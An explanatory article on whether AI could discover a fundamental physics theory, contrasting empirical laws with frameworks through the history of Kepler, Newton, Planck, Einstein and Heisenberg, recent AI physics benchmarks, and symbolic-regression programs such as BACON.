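# Could AI discover a scientific theory like general relativity or quantum mechanics?

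## What separates a theory from a formula that fits the data?

A fundamental theory in physics is a small set of principles, with a mathematical framework, from which physicists can derive many separate laws. Examples are general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, and quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that several physicists built in the 1920s. An empirical law is an equation that fits the observations but does not explain why they follow that pattern. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have been finding empirical laws since the 1970s, but none has yet produced a fundamental theory.

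People are asking in 2026 whether AI could discover a theory like general relativity, largely because it has become so good at the related work of solving physics problems. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from working physicists, most of which would take a leading expert in the area a day or less. They gave these without hints to AI agents, which are language models that can also search the web and run code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Yet Chandra and colleagues also note that agents working alone have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they have solved important open problems in mathematics. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether AI can make such a breakthrough by training a system only on what people knew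 up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did four years later (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, February 2026).

### Three ways to know where Venus will be

The motions of the planets are a good example of what an AI would have to do to discover a theory, because people have accounted for them at three quite different depths.

Babylonian astronomers predicted a planet's movements by looking up old records. A planet's movements in the sky repeat closely after a certain number of years, so a record from one such period earlier can serve as a forecast. *A Study of Babylonian Goal Year Astronomy*, a Durham University thesis, describes the texts used for this. For a given future year, the scribes gathered observations of each planet from the past year whose motions were due to repeat. For Venus the period is eight years, and *venus tablet*,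 a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives the arithmetic. Eight years last 2,922.05 days. Venus returns to the same position relative to the Sun about every 584 days, and five of those returns take 2,919.6 days. Because the two totals nearly agree, Venus, the Sun and the stars line up almost as they did eight years earlier. The difference of about two and a half days accumulates with every cycle. The method doesn't require knowing what Venus is or why it moves, but it can't predict the movements of a newly discovered planet until somebody has watched it through a full cycle.

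In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler used the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe to find three laws that hold for every planet. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it comes closer. The square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, or T² = a³ with time T in years and distance a in multiples of the Earth's distance. For Venus, a is 0.723, so a³ is 0.378 and T is the square root of that, 0.615 years. This is about 225 days, which is the length of Venus's year. The formula also works for Jupiter, and for planets that Kepler did not know about. But Kepler's laws don't explain why the formula has a square and a cube, and they don't help with tides or falling stones.

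Isaac Newton supplied the reason in 1687. In his theory a force changes a body's motion, and the more mass the body has, the less a given force changes it. Any two bodies attract each other with a force that grows with the mass of each and weakens as the square of the distance between them. Kepler's laws then follow as theorems. For a circular orbit the third one takes only a few steps:

- A planet of mass m, moving at speed v in a circle of radius r, needs an inward force of mv²/r to keep it there.
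- The Sun's gravity supplies GMm/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature.
- Setting the two equal, the planet's mass cancels and leaves v² = GM/r.
- The speed is the circumference divided by the period, 2πr/T, so T² = (4π²/GM) r³.

Kepler took the square and the cube in his third law from the data. In Newton's theory they follow from the inverse-square force, and the constant in front depends on the Sun's mass. With Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's, the same equation describes Jupiter's moons. Newton's theory also corrects Kepler's laws. The planets pull on one another, so none of them follows a perfect ellipse, and the theory predicts how much each one deviates, which nobody could have learned from Kepler's laws alone.

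Newton had to judge for himself which phenomena deserved an explanation and then propose a new framework, as 张 (2026) observed in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Kepler called his work "celestial physics" and believed he had found real explanations. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), a survey by physicists at the Technion in Israel and at MIT, notes this but argues that a discoverer's own opinion does not settle whether something is an explanation. The physicists' test is whether a discovery compresses more phenomena into a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure, and by that measure Newton is well ahead of Kepler.

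### Solutions, equations and frameworks

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three categories, according to what is new in them. The table gives some of their examples.

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Antennas, transistors | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
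| C | A mathematical framework | Calculus, the operator mathematics of quantum mechanics | ? |

The question mark is theirs. As of July 2026 they knew of no AI discovery that introduced a successful new principle or a new mathematical framework. (They also argue that AI research has been drifting away from explicit laws and towards pure prediction.)

Shalyt and colleagues say that the borders between the categories are soft. General relativity is clearly a new framework. The Schwarzschild metric, which describes spacetime around a single round mass, is technically just one solution of Einstein's equations, but it revealed black holes. Their table puts the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, in category B, but elsewhere the paper groups it with relativity as a theory built on principles. Newton's work also fits more than one category,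 since his law of gravitation is an equation and his calculus is a framework.

So the letter is a poor guide to how much a discovery matters. Shalyt and colleagues put more weight on how physicists made the discovery. They find that current AI lacks a particular method, in which physicists start from a principle such as a symmetry, guess a theory that obeys it, and only then derive predictions that an experiment could refute. Physicists have used this method for small discoveries as well as great ones. Robert Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer behave like a new kind of fluid, counts only as a new solution, but he reached it by using symmetry and simplicity to narrow down the possible mathematical forms and then guessing one.

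### What relativity and quantum mechanics assert

Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, rests on two principles. The laws of physics take the same form for all observers who move at constant velocity, and light in empty space has the same speed for all of them. It follows that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same moment, that a moving clock runs slow, and that mass is a form of energy. The theory did away with Newton's universal time and with the ether, a medium that physicists had supposed to fill space and carry light waves. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887 and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz rescued the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter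 in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. Lorentz introduced the shortening factor, √(1 − v²/c²), to explain an experiment, whereas Einstein derived the same factor from his two principles, along with the slow clocks and the energy of mass.

General relativity extends this to gravity. Matter and energy curve spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and a body in free fall follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. In this theory, the Earth orbits the Sun without any force pulling it. Einstein's equations set a measure of the curvature at each point equal to a constant times the energy and momentum there. The theory replaced Newton's gravitational force, which acted instantly across any distance and which Newton never explained. Newton's law is still a very good approximation where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, roughly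 as Kepler's laws are an approximation to Newton's. Mercury's orbit rotates by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the correct amount.

Quantum mechanics describes a particle or an atom by a wave function, a mathematical object that changes over time according to an exact equation but gives only the probabilities of measurement results. An electron bound in an atom can have only certain energies, and no particle has an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. This theory replaced the classical picture, in which every particle has a definite position and velocity at each moment and these determine its whole future. It also replaced the special rules that physicists had been adding to the classical picture since 1900. Here, too, some formulas came before the theory. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a simple formula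 for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off. Nobody knew why it worked, but forty years later physicists could derive it from quantum mechanics. Shalyt and colleagues place Max Planck's early formula for the glow of hot bodies in the same class as Kepler's laws.

General relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and physicists still have no established theory of quantum gravity that would join them.

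### The programs and the kinds of reasoning

A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings, which a training procedure adjusts on examples until the outputs are accurate. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, learned to forecast from past weather data. A language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A black-box predictor is any model that turns inputs into accurate outputs without providing a rule that a person can read. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the folded shape of a protein but gives no formula for folding. Symbolic regression instead searches through possible formulas for one that is both simple and accurate on the data. Given a table of the planets' orbital periods (T) and distances from the sun (a), such a program should return T² = a³.

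Writers on this subject also use an old division of reasoning into induction, deduction and abduction. Zahavy (2026) takes it from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind.

Induction infers a general rule from many observed cases, as Kepler did when he found his third law from the few planets known to him. Deduction derives what must follow from stated premises, and it alone guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true. Edmond Halley deduced from Newton's theory that the comet of 1682 would return around 1758. Abduction proposes a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained the irregular motion of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune near the position he had predicted.

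Zahavy and Shalyt et al. both identify abduction, or guessing an explanation for what is observed, as the weakness of present AI. But some of these guesses are much larger than others. Le Verrier explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He later tried to explain Mercury's odd motion the same way, but there was no such planet, and explaining the motion required replacing Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity. A program that could have guessed Neptune might still have been far from able to guess general relativity.

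### Help, laws and frameworks

Arguments about AI and physics often run three questions together. They have different answers at present.

AI can help physicists. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, uses it for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps agents running around the clock. Karch also contributed a problem to the test that Chandra and colleagues ran, and GPT-6 Astra caught a subtle error in his own answer. He now gives the model one of his old papers to check each day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them.

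To a degree, AI has already found a new law. The dark matter formula in the table came from symbolic regression, and it predicts how concentrated dark matter is from the distribution of mass in nearby cosmic structures. Shalyt and colleagues call it a candidate, which seems fair. A formula like this can be right without anyone having a new idea about what dark matter is.

There is no known example of AI inventing a framework, and high scores on physics problems are weak evidence of whether it could. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this. In their account, the main aim of theoretical physics is to construct theories of the world. Physicists must also ask the right questions of a theory and turn those questions into concrete calculations before they have a problem with an answer to check. The paper's 50 problems all come from that late stage. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank"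 research, in which known techniques extend a known result.

Whether a paper establishes a theory and whether an AI discovered that theory are separate questions that are easily confused. In November 2026, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a quantum theory of gravity, and news of an AI's involvement spread quickly. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model helped with several of the calculations and proofs, and that Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, also works at OpenAI. *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, by the physicist Oppenheim (2026), concludes that the paper does not come close to establishing such a theory. Even if it had, helping with calculations and proofs would not have earned the model credit for the framework, which would have depended on who supplied the governing ideas.

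## How were general relativity and quantum mechanics found?

Physicists took about 25 years to get from the first quantum formula to quantum mechanics. Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity after he began trying to reconcile special relativity with gravity. In both cases, somebody had to choose a problem, state a principle, find suitable mathematics, derive consequences and compare them with measurements. An AI would have to do all of this to discover such a theory on its own. Data helped far more with some steps than with others, and far more with quantum mechanics than with general relativity.

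### Planck's formula of October 1900

If a hot object absorbs all the light that falls on it, the spectrum of its glow (how much energy it gives off at each frequency) depends only on its temperature. Physicists call this glow black-body radiation, and in the 1890s experimenters in Berlin measured it through a small hole in a heated cavity. Wilhelm Wien had proposed a formula in which the energy falls off exponentially at high frequencies, and it fitted the measurements well. In 1899 Max Planck, a theorist in Berlin, believed he had derived Wien's formula from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy, a measure of disorder, never decreases in an isolated system.

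Nauenberg (2016), in *Max Planck and the birth of the quantum hypothesis*, reconstructs what happened next. On Sunday 7 October 1900 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens visited Planck and told him that new measurements at long infrared wavelengths disagreed with Wien. At those wavelengths the radiation was simply proportional to the temperature. Planck had been treating the cavity as if it held many tiny electric oscillators, each trading energy with the radiation at its own frequency. He now looked for a formula that would cover both ends of the spectrum:

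- He worked with a quantity R, the reciprocal of the second derivative of an oscillator's entropy S with respect to its energy U.
- Wien's formula, which was right at high frequencies, makes R proportional to U.
- Rubens's measurements, at low frequencies, make R proportional to U².
- Planck added the two terms together. In modern notation, R = −U(hν + U)/k, where ν is the frequency, k is Boltzmann's constant and h is a new constant.
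- The rate at which entropy changes with energy is 1/T, where T is the temperature. Integrating once therefore gives the average energy of an oscillator, U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), and from that the whole spectrum.

Planck presented the formula on 19 October. Rubens visited him the next morning to say he had checked the formula overnight and it agreed with his measurements at every point.

This was still only an empirical law. Nauenberg points out that Planck had no grounds for excluding a term in U³, and considers it pure accident that the simplest sum was exact. But Planck had a reason for choosing to fit R. He recalled that everybody else was studying how the intensity of the radiation depended on temperature, while he suspected that the key was how entropy depended on energy. His choice also made the two ends of the spectrum easier to combine, because one is an exponential and the other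 a straight line, but in terms of R they are just U and U².

### The energy elements of December

Planck wasn't satisfied with a formula he had reached, in his words, by "lucky intuition", and he began looking for a derivation the same day. He turned to an 1877 paper by the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who had related the entropy of a gas to the number of ways, W, in which its molecules can share their energy. Planck wrote the relation as S = k log W. To make the ways countable, Boltzmann had divided the energy into small equal units. For example, two molecules can share three units in four ways: 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. At the end of his calculation, Boltzmann let the units shrink to zero, because energy is continuous in classical physics.

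Planck already knew from his October formula what the entropy had to be. Nauenberg thinks he probably worked backwards from it to W, the number of ways to distribute the energy among the oscillators, and recognised one of Boltzmann's expressions. The two expressions for W match only if the energy units keep a fixed size, E = hν, proportional to the oscillator's frequency. Planck presented this derivation on 14 December 1900. His value for h was 6.55 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, about one per cent below the modern value.

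The reason the units matter is clearer in a later form of the argument. The probability that an oscillator has energy E falls off as e^(−E/kT). If E can take any value, the average energy is kT at every frequency. If E can only be 0, hν, 2hν and so on, the average is Planck's hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1). At low frequencies this is almost exactly kT. At high frequencies a single unit is far more energy than heat is likely to supply, so most oscillators have no energy.

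The energy of the radiation is this average multiplied by the number of ways light can vibrate in the cavity, which is 8πν²/c³ per unit of volume and frequency, where c is the speed of light. The classical result is 8πν²kT/c³, which grows with the square of the frequency, so the total over all frequencies is infinite. In Planck's formula, the exponential in the denominator eventually outgrows any power of ν, so the total is finite. The table gives the total energy from zero up to a maximum frequency for both formulas, in units of 8π(kT)⁴/(hc)³.

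| Highest frequency included, as hν/kT | Classical total | Planck's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 333 | 6.43 |
| 100 | 333,333 | 6.49 |
| 1,000 | 333,333,333 | 6.49 |

Planck introduced quanta to justify a formula that already worked. Textbooks often imply that he did it to get rid of the infinity, which physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. But according to Nauenberg, Planck seems not to have known about the problem in 1900, and Paul Ehrenfest named it several years later.

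Historians also disagree about whether Planck thought that energy really came in lumps. Olivier Darrigol sorts their positions in an essay in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000). Martin Klein held that Planck's argument required oscillators with discrete energies, even if Planck did not see how revolutionary this was. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck took the oscillators' energy to be continuous until after 1906. Allan Needell and others think that Planck left the matter open because it wasn't what he cared about. Planck's recollections don't support Klein. In a 1931 letter, he called his use of energy quanta "an act of desperation" and a purely formal assumption. So Planck may have published an equation containing the central idea of quantum theory some years before he believed that idea.

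### Light quanta

Einstein took the idea literally in March 1905. His paper *Concerning an Heuristic Point of View* begins by showing that classical physics gives the radiation an infinite total energy. Einstein (1905) then used Wien's formula, which was reliable at high frequencies, to calculate how the entropy of radiation with energy E changes when its volume goes from V₀ to V. In modern notation, the change is k(E/hν) ln(V/V₀).

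He compared this with a gas of n molecules that move independently. The probability of finding all n molecules within a volume V of a container of volume V₀ is (V/V₀)ⁿ, so by Boltzmann's relation the entropy changes by kn ln(V/V₀). The two expressions are the same if n = E/hν. High-frequency radiation therefore behaves thermodynamically like a collection of independent particles, each with energy hν.

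John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, calls this Einstein's "miraculous argument". In *Atoms, entropy, quanta*, Norton (2006) writes that the thermal measurements showed a pattern characteristic of separate, localised components, which Einstein knew how to recognise from his other work that spring. *Atoms Entropy Quanta* explains that he applied the same reasoning to sugar molecules in water in his doctoral dissertation, and to particles visible under a microscope in his paper on Brownian motion.

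The paper also made a prediction unrelated to heat. When light knocks electrons out of a metal, the fastest should have energy hν − P, where P is the energy an electron needs to leave the metal. Brighter light should free more electrons but not faster ones. For sodium, P is about 2.3 electronvolts (eV). A quantum of violet light carries about 3.1 eV, so the fastest electrons should come out with about 0.8 eV. A quantum of deep red light carries about 1.8 eV, so deep red light should free no electrons, however bright. The American physicist Robert Millikan confirmed the equation about ten years later.

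### From rules about atoms to quantum mechanics

*The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (Küçük, 2025) follows the original papers from Planck through Einstein and Niels Bohr to the mid-1920s. In 1913 Bohr derived Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen by assuming that the electron can occupy only certain orbits and gives off light when it drops from one to another. He had to add a rule specifying which orbits were allowed, and physicists could not get similar rules to work for helium.

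In June 1925, Werner Heisenberg, then 23, gave up the idea of electron orbits. Duncan and Janssen note in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* that historians widely agree his new approach grew out of a paper he had written with Hendrik Kramers on how atoms scatter light. He made the decisive advance on the North Sea island of Helgoland, where he had gone to escape hay fever and work undisturbed. He replaced the classical formula for an electron's position along its orbit with an array of numbers, one for each pair of atomic states, as *Quantum Uncertainty and Particle Trajectories* (2026) describes.

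Nobody had observed an electron's orbit, but spectroscopists could measure the frequency and brightness of the light that an atom emits when it passes from a state n to a state m. The array's entry for that transition is x(n,m). To do mechanics, Heisenberg also needed the square of the position, and the measured spectra were a guide to calculating it. The frequency for going from n to k, plus the frequency for going from k to m, equals the frequency for going from n to m directly. A squaring rule consistent with this is to multiply x(n,k) by x(k,m) and add up the products for every intermediate state k.

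With this rule, multiplying two different arrays A and B generally gives a different answer from multiplying B and A. Max Born, Heisenberg's superior in Göttingen, recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, which mathematicians already knew well. According to *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023), Born also guessed the equation at the heart of the new theory and then proved it with Pascual Jordan. For position q and momentum p,

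qp − pq = ih/2π,

where i is the square root of −1. In classical physics the right-hand side would be zero.

Physicists still find it hard to see how Heisenberg reached his result. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate in particle physics, called the paper "pure magic". In *Understanding Heisenberg's 'Magical' Paper of July 1925*, Aitchison and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Heisenberg leaving out most of his calculations, and they fill in the kind they think he did. Heisenberg himself was unsure of the result. Around the time he gave Born the manuscript, he wrote to his father that his work was not going especially well, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*.

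Erwin Schrödinger reached the same energies a few months later from a quite different starting point. In 1924 Louis de Broglie had proposed that a particle with momentum p has a wavelength of h/p, and in 1926 Schrödinger published an equation for such waves. Discrete energies then appear for the same reason that a guitar string plays only certain notes. Take an electron of mass m shut in a box of length L:

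- A whole number n of half-wavelengths must fit between the walls, so the wavelength is 2L/n.
- The momentum is then h divided by the wavelength, or nh/2L.
- The energy, p²/2m, can therefore only be n²h²/8mL², with n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Schrödinger's equation let him derive what Bohr had to assume as a rule. The mathematician David Hilbert had already suggested to Born and Heisenberg in Göttingen that they look for a differential equation behind their matrices, but they dismissed this as a retreat to classical pictures. *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) relates that Hilbert later laughed at them, since they could have had the equation six months earlier.

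In 1926, Schrödinger showed that the two approaches were equivalent, and Born proposed that the waves give probabilities. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) counts three groups that found a version of quantum mechanics at almost the same time, and dates its full mathematical form to 1927. This suggests that by 1925 the data and partial results had greatly narrowed the possible theories, and that someone could find the theory without thinking like Heisenberg.

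### Gravity and the falling box

General relativity was much more the work of one person. In 1907 the editor Johannes Stark asked Einstein, who was still a patent clerk in Bern, for a review article on special relativity. Einstein checked each branch of physics against the new theory and found that he could make all of them compatible with it except gravity. As Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone*, the Sun's pull on the Earth in Newton's theory depends on where the Sun is now, but special relativity has no "now" that all observers share.

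Most experts didn't see a crisis, because they could modify Newton's theory so that gravity travelled at the speed of light. The Earth would then respond to any movement of the Sun after about eight minutes. There were many such theories, and all of them changed Newton's predictions only slightly. Einstein noticed that in these theories a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference was too small for any experiment to detect, and other physicists who knew of it ignored it. Einstein took it as a sign that the approach was wrong, because it broke Galileo's rule that all bodies fall at the same rate.

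The rule depends on a coincidence that Newton's theory does not explain. A body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists acceleration, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body's acceleration is proportional to its gravitational mass divided by its inertial mass, so all bodies fall alike only if this ratio is the same for all of them. Newton used pendulums to confirm that the ratio is constant to one part in a thousand, and later experiments confirmed it to one part in a billion, according to Zahavy.

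Einstein's explanation was the principle of equivalence. In one thought experiment, a physicist wakes up in a closed box far from any star, while something pulls the box upwards at a steadily increasing speed. Objects the physicist lets go of seem to fall, all at exactly the same rate, because the floor is really coming up to meet them. Einstein proposed that this is a gravitational field like any other, and that the physicist could not detect a difference by any experiment.

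The principle let him analyse one case of gravity with special relativity alone. A flash of light crossing the box must appear to curve downwards, because the box speeds up during the crossing. If the box is three metres wide and accelerates at the rate of gravity on Earth, the crossing takes a hundred-millionth of a second and the light drops by less than the width of a proton. Clocks near the floor must also run slower than clocks near the ceiling. Einstein assumed that real gravity has the same effects, and realised in 1911 that astronomers might see starlight bend near the Sun during an eclipse.

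### Curved geometry and the error of 1913

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time, in which the speed of light varied from place to place and represented the field. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, shows that this theory violated the conservation of momentum. Einstein fixed this by adding a term to the equation, but the equivalence principle then held only for infinitely small regions. He wrote that he had taken this step with difficulty.

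Another thought experiment suggested the mathematics Einstein needed. If a disk is ten feet in diameter, ten one-foot rulers fit across the middle and about 31 fit around the edge. If the disk spins so fast that its edge moves at 60% of the speed of light, the rulers along the edge shrink to four-fifths of their length, because they lie in the direction of motion, and about 39 of them fit. The rulers across the middle do not shrink. The ratio of circumference to diameter is therefore no longer π, so ordinary geometry fails. If acceleration is equivalent to gravity, ordinary geometry might fail in a gravitational field too.

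Einstein did not know the mathematics of curved spaces with many dimensions. He asked for help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, who found a 1901 article by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita on what is now called tensor calculus. It lets physicists write equations that keep the same form in any system of coordinates, a property called general covariance. Einstein wanted this property because he hoped to treat observers in every state of motion equally.

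In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a draft of general relativity, which historians call the "Entwurf" (German for "sketch"). In his part of the paper, Grossmann wrote down nearly the same expression for curvature as the one in the final theory, but rejected it because he thought it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. Einstein's Zurich notebook shows that he had considered the final equations about three years before he published them, according to Janssen and Renn's *Untying the Knot*.

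Historians still debate exactly what went wrong. In *Einstein for Everyone*, Norton identifies two things that misled Einstein. Einstein was convinced that the Sun's gravity affected only time and left the space around it exactly flat, but in the correct theory that space is curved too. The correct theory still gives Newton's law, because slow-moving bodies respond almost entirely to the effect on time. Newton's law therefore doesn't require flat space, but Einstein and Grossmann tested their equations as if it did. Einstein also found it hard to stop treating coordinates as physically real, and he devised a mistaken argument that generally covariant equations were impossible.

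So Einstein derived other equations from the conservation of energy and momentum. They held only in certain coordinate systems, and he defended them for over two years. He was lucky that nobody tested them properly, because his theory at that time gave only half the correct deflection of starlight. In August 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to the Crimea to photograph an eclipse, and good photographs would have contradicted the theory. But the First World War broke out, and the Russians interned Freundlich and confiscated his equipment.

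### The field equations of November 1915

During 1915 Einstein found that the Entwurf equations did not treat rotation as he had believed and that his argument for their uniqueness failed. He already knew that they gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. He went back to general covariance and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks, each correcting the one before, while Hilbert was working on the same problem. The fourth paper, dated 25 November, contained the final equations. In modern notation they are

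R_μν − ½ g_μν R = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν.

The labels μ and ν each stand for time or one of the three directions of space. This makes sixteen combinations, but some repeat, so there are ten separate equations.

- **g_μν** is the metric. At every point it gives the distances and times between neighbouring events, as Pythagoras' theorem does for flat space. It is the unknown that one solves for.
- **R_μν** is the Ricci tensor, a measure of curvature that one calculates from the way the metric changes from point to point. Roughly, it describes whether a small cloud of freely falling particles starts to shrink.
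- **R** is a single number for the curvature at each point, which one gets by combining the components of R_μν.
- **T_μν** describes the matter: the density of its energy and momentum, how these flow, and its pressure.
- **8πG/c⁴** contains Newton's constant G and the speed of light. In standard units it is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³, which is why it takes something like a planet or a star to curve spacetime noticeably.

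Einstein added the term with the ½ last, writing it in an equivalent form on the other side of the equation. With this term, the left-hand side satisfies a mathematical identity that guarantees the conservation of energy and momentum in every coordinate system. Norton notes that, conversely, the conservation laws single out this combination if the left-hand side contains only the metric and its first and second derivatives, with the second derivatives appearing in the simplest way. Einstein had used an early version of this method of working from the conservation laws to derive his wrong equations in 1913.

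### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 arcseconds of this movement per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Astronomers had measured about 43 more. In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit and e is a measure of how stretched the orbit is. With the values for Mercury:

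- GM is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s², so the top line is 2.50 × 10²¹.
- a is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres and e is 0.206, so a(1 − e²) is 5.55 × 10¹⁰ metres. Multiplying by c², which is 8.99 × 10¹⁶, gives 4.98 × 10²⁷.
- Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
- Mercury goes round the Sun every 87.97 days, or 415.2 times a century, and 415.2 × 0.1035 is 43.0 arcseconds.

Nobody adjusted any number in the calculation to fit Mercury. The Entwurf theory had given about 18 arcseconds. Einstein announced the correct figure on 18 November, a week before he had the final equations. He could do this because his equations for empty space were already right.

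Adjusting Newton's formula could also have produced the 43 arcseconds. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Newton's theory gives the right orbit for Mercury if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This is a smaller change than curved spacetime and works just as well for Mercury, but it later failed for the Moon.

### How much the data helped

In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton contrasts general relativity with Einstein's two great discoveries of 1905, special relativity and the light quantum. Those two were in a sense already encoded in experimental results, and Einstein worked out how to decode them. For general relativity, he had little more than the long-known fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. Zahavy makes the same observation and uses it to argue that current language models could not have discovered general relativity.

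Accounts differ on what led Einstein to special relativity. Zahavy presents the theory as his resolution of the Michelson-Morley experiment. Asimov Press tells the story in a similar order, but traces his inspiration to when he was sixteen and imagined what he would see if he rode alongside a beam of light. Norton starts instead from the theory of electricity and magnetism that Einstein had studied, which summed up a century of experiments. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. It mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether but doesn't name Michelson, and Einstein was later inconsistent about how much the Michelson-Morley experiment had mattered to him. On either account, special relativity had far more experimental support than general relativity did.

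Norton also doubts that Einstein's principles were enough to lead him to the final theory. Einstein hoped to make all motion relative and to show that a body's inertia comes from the other masses in the universe, but he later judged that the finished theory did not fully achieve the second aim. In 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that general covariance is almost empty as a physical principle, since a clever enough theorist can write nearly any theory in generally covariant form. Norton thinks that more mundane requirements did much to lead Einstein to the theory, such as conserving energy and agreeing with Newton's theory where it is accurate. When the equivalence principle conflicted with the conservation of momentum, Einstein kept the conservation law.

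| Step | Quantum mechanics | Help from data | General relativity | Help from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Explain the glow of hot bodies and the spectra of atoms | A great deal: precise measurements that existing theories did not fit | Reconcile gravity with special relativity | Almost none: Newton's theory had one small known failure |
| Stating a principle | Energy comes in units of hν; describe atoms by transitions instead of orbits | A great deal: Planck's formula already fitted, and orbits had failed for helium | Acceleration is equivalent to gravity | One fact, known since Galileo |
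| Finding the mathematics | Boltzmann's counting, matrices, a wave equation | Some: the way that measured frequencies add up | Tensor calculus, from Grossmann's library search | None |
| Deriving | Energy levels from the matrices or the waves | Little | Eight years' work, including two on the wrong equations | Little: Newton's law as a check, and Mercury as a warning |
| Testing | Spectra, and electrons knocked out of metals | A great deal, much of it already measured | Mercury's orbit; starlight at the 1919 eclipse | Decisive, but only one of the two results existed in 1915 |

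## How do programs find equations in data?

Within two weeks of hearing about Rubens's new measurements in October 1900, Planck had found a formula that fitted them. Symbolic regression programs can do this step too. They find both the shape of the formula and the numbers in it, whereas in ordinary curve fitting a person chooses the shape, such as a straight line, and the computer works out only the numbers.

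### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON in the late 1970s and developed it further with Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon. In its simplest form, it follows three rules:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row of the table, report that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, multiply them.

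These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law. In the table, D is a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance, and P is its period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so BACON forms D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is almost the same for all three planets.

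BACON has to allow some tolerance to treat 1.000 and 1.001 as equal, but the difference is real. In Newton's theory, D³/P² depends on the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. A program that treats the difference as measurement error finds Kepler's law but discards a clue to the theory behind it.

People can find Kepler's law in much the same way. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people worked on the planets' distances and periods without knowing what the numbers were. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

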